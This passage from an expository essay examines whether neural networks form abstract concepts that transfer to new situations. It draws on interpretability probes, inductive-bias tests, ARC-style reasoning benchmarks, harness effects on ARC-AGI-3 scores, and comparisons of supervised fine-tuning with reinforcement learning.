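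The network's representation of the board itself also seems to come from many small rules. Other researchers traced the network's calculations neuron by neuron, in an analysis that *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites in support of its own results. One neuron, for example, becomes active when somebody has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which is wrong in some positions and has to be corrected by later layers. It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

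This does not necessarily mean the network learned the game badly. A person can replay a game move by move, but as Nanda and colleagues point out, the network would need one layer per move to do the same. With eight layers for up to 60 moves, it has to do most of its work in parallel, and many local checks may be the best method available. An ordinary program that tests for legal moves also checks one line of squares after another.

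The difference could matter for transfer, because a program with one general rule for trapping discs could apply it to a larger board, while a network with a separate rule for each place on the board would have to learn new ones. Neither the probes nor the interventions would detect this difference, because both test the network only on the board it trained on.

### What a network learns from new data

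Vafa and colleagues test a pretrained network by measuring its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from limited data. If a network has learned how planets move during pretraining, it should use what it learned when it is trained on a new task about planets. Their inductive bias probe works as follows for a game such as Othello.

1. They choose the structure they are looking for, here the state of the board.
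2. They assign 0 or 1 to each board at random and collect 100 move sequences with these labels. Two sequences that lead to the same board always get the same label.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on these examples, then repeat the process with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. They compare the copies' predictions for pairs of sequences that were not in the new training data.

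They calculate two scores:

R = how often two sequences with the same board get the same prediction,

D = how often two sequences with different boards get different predictions.

R and D are both rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that always outputs 1 has a perfect R but a D of 0, so neither score is sufficient alone. Unlike an ordinary probe, the method does not depend on how the network encodes the board, because it only tests which sequences the network treats alike.

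Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' states, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that together determine the motion in Newton's theory. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states.

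They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After the network had learned from 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its other predictions were poor. In a larger test, the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times, so the search itself worked.

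One objection is that a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a network given only positions has no good way to infer that mass, which appears in the force formula. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this by training another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. They also gave it two labelled points from each trajectory, which could help it learn quantities that stay constant along the trajectory. The results were still poor, and the best formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. But predicting an orbit does not require force. Kepler described the shapes of orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a network trained only to continue orbits needs no more than that kind of description.

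Three large language models from 2025 also mostly failed to predict the forces from 10 examples per solar system. That test was small, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

In a simpler world, an agent moves left or right along a line with a few positions. The networks scored well with two positions, but their scores fell as the number rose to five. With five positions, a transformer had an R of 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a memory after each move, had 0.78. Both always chose legal moves, so choosing legal moves was poor evidence that a network would use the agent's position when it learned something new.

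### Does the score predict transfer?

Vafa and colleagues compared five networks pretrained on Othello with networks of the same designs without pretraining. They also fine-tuned all of them on new tasks that depend only on the board, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the network without pretraining first, then the figure for the pretrained one.

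| Network | R (same board) | D (different boards) | Accuracy at judging who has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 75.5% / 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 78.6% / 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 | 75.4% / 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 81.6% / 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 | 82.1% / 97.0% |

Pretraining on legal moves improved every network's accuracy on this task and on two others. This is good evidence that networks learn something from prediction that helps with new tasks about the same world. But the transformer improved by 20 points although its R did not rise and its D fell, so the inductive bias scores did not measure whatever helped it.

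Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transferred better. They combined the two scores as R/(1 − D) and published correlations of between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on the new tasks, but left out the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published figures for all ten networks gives almost the same sizes, but a higher combined score goes with worse performance. For example, the RNN without pretraining has the highest combined score, about 23 (0.228/0.010), because its predictions differ for almost any two boards, which makes its D 0.990. Yet it was one of the two worst at judging who had more discs.

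R alone does correlate with better accuracy on the three tasks, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 by the same calculation. With only ten networks, half of them pretrained, even this correlation may mostly reflect the difference between pretrained networks and the rest. The probe's results on planets do not depend on this correlation, but the claim that the probe predicts transfer is not well supported.

The same study suggests that the networks may have learned to group boards by their legal moves instead of learning the full board. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. Every network treated such boards more alike than boards with different legal moves. For the transformer, D was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced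 one that contained mistakes but had exactly the right legal moves.

This result can be consistent with the probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with that accuracy would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time. The two methods also test different things. A probe can pick out the board from everything else in a network's activity, while a network that learns from 100 new examples may rely on some other feature. Even if a network has a concept and uses it for the original task, later training may not build on it, which is the same worry Wentworth had about human values.

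### The same image from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that a network can perform well even when it is badly organised inside. They call this problem a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate pieces, like a program with a different copy of its addition routine everywhere it adds numbers. It is entangled if concepts that should be independent affect one another, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them. Ideally, the network would have one piece for each concept and keep unrelated concepts apart.

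Their demonstration uses very small networks that each produce a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the image. The researchers can also display each internal neuron's activity as an image to see how the network builds the final picture.

Researchers studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing which ones to develop further. One of these networks draws a skull, and the researchers used ordinary gradient-based training to make another network produce the same skull. The outputs matched, but the images formed inside the two networks looked very different. The bred network built the skull from orderly parts, while the trained one was largely disorganised.

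Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights to see how the image changed. In a well-organised network that draws a face, changing one weight might widen both eyes together and leave the rest alone, while in a fractured network it might distort one eye and part of the background. They report that the bred networks were far better at varying meaningful features in this way.

The two networks output the same colour for every pixel, so no test of their outputs could have revealed the difference. Held-out test levels and even adversarial searches have the same limit, because two policies could behave identically in every situation and still differ in how well they would learn the next task.

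Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fractured representations make large language models worse at generalising where training data are sparse, at creative work and at continued learning, but they use the image networks only as an analogy. They do not claim that gradient-based training always produces fractured representations, and they think any method that optimises for one fixed goal may produce them.

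The analogy is uncertain for two reasons. First, the trained network had to learn only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded reusable parts. Johnston and Fusi's networks formed abstract representations only when they had several tasks, and a large model has many more. Second, people had selected the bred networks' ancestors for features they found interesting, which may have favoured symmetric, recognisable parts at every stage. The comparison therefore shows that networks organised very differently can behave the same way, but not which kind of organisation large-scale pretraining tends to produce. The Othello network's separate rules for different parts of the board look like fracture, but it also has a single, easy-to-use direction for "mine" and "yours" on each square.

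### Pretraining on simple parts of a task

Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*. Their task combines a logical rule, a sensory rule and a movement rule. For example, a person might have to decide whether two stimuli are both red and answer with the left index finger. There are four rules of each kind, so there are 64 combinations. People who had practised only four combinations got 84.2% right on new ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

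The researchers pretrained a small network with two hidden layers on parts of the task. Some exercises used a single rule, such as telling red from other features or pressing the button for the left index finger, and others combined two rules. They then tested the network on all 64 full combinations without further training. In another experiment, they trained it on four combinations after pretraining and tested it on new ones.

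| Pretraining | All combinations, no practice | New combinations, after practice on four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 28.8% |
| Single rules | 31.5% | 58.0% |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6% | 86.8% |
| Both | 92.2% | Not reported |

Learning the individual rules barely helped until the network also had some training in combining them. A network without pretraining reached 96.0% on four unseen combinations only after training on the other 60. It needed up to 4.23 times as many examples as the network with both kinds of pretraining, even counting that network's pretraining examples.

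To measure how abstract the representations were, Ito and colleagues used a parallelism score. They took the change in internal activity when one rule replaced another, for example "either" instead of "both", and checked whether it was the same whatever the other rules were. For two such changes v and w, the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

v·w / (|v| |w|).

If the change is (1, 0) when the other rule is "red" and (0.8, 0.6) when it is "vertical", the score is 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that swapping the rule always moves the activity in the same direction, so a later layer could process the swap the same way in a new combination of rules.

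Pretraining raised this score. As the combined pretraining went on, the score and the accuracy on full combinations rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly improved generalisation. The correlation does not establish this, because many things improve during training and the researchers did not alter the representations separately to test whether accuracy changed.

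The researchers also designed the pretraining for the final task. They knew which rules it would combine, built exercises for each rule and supplied the correct answers. Their results show that a simple network can learn reusable concepts through supervised training when someone knows which concepts to teach and chooses the exercises well, but not that a network would find such concepts by predicting images or text. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the task's structure, and they tested only one type of task.

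### Matching methods to requirements

The methods test different requirements for an abstract concept, so a positive result from one cannot stand in for the others.

| Method | Requirement it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | Presence | Whether the network uses the information |
| Removing a variable | Use | Whether the removal also damaged something else |
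| Setting a variable to a new value | Use; some stability if the new value creates an unfamiliar situation | Whether the concept survives other changes |
| Inductive bias probe | Stability across inputs that share a state, and use in new learning | Where the information is in the network |
| Changing single weights | How separately the network handles different features | Whether the organisation affects performance on new inputs |
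| Parallelism score | Presence, and stability across the combinations measured | Whether the network uses the direction |

The Othello network only predicts legal moves, so it is not a policy for playing well. A closer case is Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network chooses moves and estimates who will win. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that this network internally represents good future moves, and that in certain positions its output depends heavily on these representations. This is evidence that look-ahead is both present and used in a real policy. But Leela learned from self-play, as KataGo did, so its look-ahead came from training to play chess, not from pretraining without rewards.

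## Tests of language models on unfamiliar problems

Unlike Leela's network, language models begin with unsupervised pretraining, on far more data than any robot or game-playing agent receives. They are therefore the largest test of the claim that pretraining produces concepts that work in new situations. If it does, these models should be able to solve problems unlike anything in their training text.

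Their results are also the hardest to interpret, because prediction is only the first phase of their training. Developers then usually train the model on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, much as behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's movements. They then use reinforcement learning, which might reward any correct final answer, however the model reached it. The finished system may also write out long chains of reasoning, run code and keep notes. A test score reflects the combined effect of all of this. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it included a supposedly new problem or many similar ones.

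### A small puzzle with two solutions

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can find a rule it hasn't met before. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which Chollet chose for being close to what people are born with.

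Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Here is a made-up puzzle with grids one row high.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, yellow, orange (2 4 7) | yellow (4) |
| Example 2 | blue, green, light blue (1 3 8) | green (3) |
| Test | red, grey, maroon (2 5 9) | ? |

A person who sees the colours will probably keep the middle cell and answer grey. A model that reads the numbers could instead sort them and take the second smallest, which is 5, also grey. Both rules fit both examples, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. On the input 5 2 9, the first rule would give 2 and the second would give 5.

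The number codes are arbitrary. If the experimenter swapped the codes for red and grey throughout, a person looking at the colours would see no difference, but the sorting rule would fail on the first example, which would read 5 4 7.

### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, gave a very similar rule for a real puzzle about the middle of a row. The rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, and the model's answer was correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute.

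*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of puzzles easier than those in ARC, partly because ARC might be too hard to be informative. ConceptARC groups its puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and varies how each concept appears. A solver that has the concept should be able to solve all the variants. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was still far behind people on these puzzles, and that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did worse than the text-only version.

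In the 2025 study, the researchers gave 480 tasks to three newer models and asked each for the output grid and a rule in words. They sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or were wrong. The human data came from an earlier study, in which people saw only images. The models in this table had a moderate reasoning budget and could run Python code.

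| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images | Correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% (text) |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not comparable | about 7% (images) |

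When the grids were given as text, o3 got slightly more of them right than people did, but for more than a quarter of its correct grids it stated a rule that missed the concept. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they often misjudged its size. Without Python to run image-processing software, o3 got only 5.6% of the image grids right. A model can therefore recognise a concept and still fail because it misreads the image.

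The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People therefore combined a correct grid with the intended concept on between 54% of tasks, if none of those rules expressed the concept, and 68%, if all of them did. The figure for o3 is at most 55%. People probably used the intended concepts more often than o3, but the size of the difference is uncertain. People also saw colours while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with numbers.

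A model may not have followed the rule it stated. The researchers found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules are reasonable evidence of what the model did, but nobody checked this by altering the model's internal activity. The rules also changed from run to run. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only a little over half of the tasks. If a model uses a concept in one run and a sorting trick in another, it is hard to say whether it has the concept.

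### Ten test grids for every rule

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects in it and an action to perform on them. A scene might contain a yellow frame with red markers around and inside it. Selecting the markers inside the frame and turning them green gives a puzzle about inside and outside, while selecting whatever lies above an object gives one about above and below.

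One study created 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tried them on eight language models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. Its accuracy ranged from 83% on puzzles about the centre of something to 33% on puzzles about counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

That last number is lower than it would be if a model either knew a rule or didn't. In that case, a model that got 63.5% of the grids right would get all ten right on 63.5% of the puzzles. If it instead had an independent 63.5% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on only 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%, of the puzzles. The real figure lies between the two. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in copying a large grid, which would count as complete failures here, and some from rules that work on most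 grids but not all.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that, in the models' internal activity, puzzles clustered more by the operation they required, such as moving or recolouring objects, than by the 16 concepts. Two puzzles about moving things could lie close together even if one concerned containers and the other height. This suggests that the models form abstractions that recur across different rules, but not the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind. The clustering is evidence that the models represent the operation, but it does not show whether they use this information to solve the puzzles.

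### Games without instructions

An ARC puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it. The problem of brittle policies is closer to that of an agent in a new environment, which has to find out what its actions do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting, then plan a way to win. The games use no language or outside knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists exploration, planning, memory and acquiring a goal as the abilities the foundation meant the games to require.

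The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games won. People can solve every environment. The systems below played games that the foundation keeps private.

| 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best system at release | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
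| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's own context management | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was uneven. After the release, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.16% for a single model, which beat five public games that no earlier model had finished. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

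A model's score on the older puzzles is a poor predictor of its score on the games. In the same list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles, and they are close on the harder second set (83.9% and 81.7%). On the games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%. However, the software a model uses to play can greatly change its score, and the list doesn't show which software each model used.

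### What the harness changes

A harness is the software between a model and a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, passes the model's action back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that play can continue.

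Suppose a model works out on its twelfth move that a blue switch rotates a bridge. If it doesn't write this down, the standard harness discards the discovery, and the model may need several more moves to rediscover it. Similarly, in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game, the agent that remembered its wrong guesses did much better than the one that didn't.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

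| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in one harness than with maximum effort in the other. The article also corrects a comparison that TNW and many other outlets had published between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

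OpenAI had complained about the official set-up before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and enabling compaction tripled its score. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark but may use general settings open to every customer, provided they state the settings and the cost.

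The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in it. The adapter measures what a customer can get from the product. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, since people remember their earlier moves without writing them down. But Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference between its best scores reflects what it could remember and is not evidence about whether it had learned better concepts.

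The format of a game also affects how well models play it. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. Leading systems had scored below 1% on the original games in March 2026. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the text versions are not exact copies and may be easier. The result still suggests that part of the early failure came from difficulty reading the grids, as with the images in ConceptARC.

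With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Astra took notes on the games in its own compact notation. For example, "extend8 to3" meant changing the length of one coloured mechanism. Other entries gave the coordinates of controls or the rules for what happens when objects meet. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. Because Astra played from them, they are better evidence that it used a concept than an internal cluster would be. However, ARC Prize did not report editing the notes to see whether Astra's moves changed.

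### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

To isolate the effect of one training phase, an experimenter has to vary that phase and hold the others fixed. Chu and colleagues (2025) did this for the phases after pretraining in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave a pretrained model for images and text a little supervised fine-tuning, then continued training from that same point with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

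In one task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Under the training rule, a king, 10, 2 and 2 make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. With the king worth 13, the model needs a different solution, such as 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2. In the other task, the model had to follow a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. To test the effect of changes in appearance, the researchers trained on black cards and tested on red ones, or trained in New York and tested in other cities.

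| What changed in the test | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, streets in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, streets in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

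Reinforcement learning improved every score, and further fine-tuning lowered every one. The gains varied in size, and after a rise from 11.5% to 15.0% the model still failed most card games under the new values. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% may also overstate how much ability the fine-tuned model lost, since a model that keeps answering "north" when the test requires "left" will fail even if it can work out the route.

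Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not fully replace fine-tuning, because the model first needed some fine-tuning to stabilize the format of its answers.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, looks for the cause in the training data, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the gap. Reinforcement learning already does some filtering by difficulty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model learns from how far each reward is from its average reward on that problem. If it succeeds with probability p, the average distance is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time, about 0.02 for one it solves once in a hundred tries, and zero for one it always or never solves. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards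 the given answer even on problems that are far too hard for it, where memorising may be the only way to produce that answer.

The same paper cites evidence that distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked answers, can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning, particularly for fairly small models. So "SFT memorises" is too broad a claim. It describes results from particular training examples on two tasks, and better examples might change the outcome.

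### Crediting pretraining

Both branches of Chu and colleagues' experiment started from the same pretrained model, so their results do not measure how much pretraining contributed. It may have contributed a lot, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces at least occasionally, and a network with random weights would hardly ever produce a valid route through New York. But the useful concepts may have existed before reinforcement learning began, or reinforcement learning may have built them from cruder representations.

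If the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 stayed hidden, Astra could not have recalled their solutions, so the system as a whole must have worked out unfamiliar rules and goals during play to score as highly as it did. That is strong evidence against the view that systems built on language models can only repeat what they have seen. ARC Prize stresses that this evidence is limited to games with fixed rules and a definite end, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

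New games can also resemble games a model has trained on. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of small games made to resemble the public ones. The hidden games would then be more like unseen Procgen levels than a new environment, and a perfect score would show that the training set was varied enough. Nobody outside the companies can check whether a model was trained this way.

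Some systems attempt the older ARC puzzles without any language pretraining. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with about 7 million parameters that scored roughly 45% on the first set of puzzles and 8% on the second. CompressARC, which uses no pretraining and no data beyond the puzzle it is solving, scored between 20% and 34% on the first set and about 4% on the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmarks, concludes that training on individual puzzles at test time can outperform pretrained models. These results show that a system can reach a moderate score on unfamiliar puzzles without pretraining, but not that pretraining is useless, since GPT-6.2 scored far higher, at 98.5% and 95.8% on the two sets.

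Mondorf and colleagues' results show the same thing within a single test. VARC, a system they trained from scratch on generated puzzles, averaged 17.6%, and TRM averaged 7.4%. Two pretrained language models, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, scored 10.5% and 7.1%. VARC had an advantage because its training puzzles came from the same generator as the test, and it solved almost none of the puzzles about order.

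The best model in that test, Qwen3.5-27B, scored six times as high as Qwen3-32B, although it is slightly smaller and both were first trained to predict text. Better pretraining data could explain the difference, but so could more reinforcement learning or practice on ARC-like puzzles. Measuring what pretraining adds would require giving the same later training to a network without pretraining, and nobody has published that comparison for a leading model.
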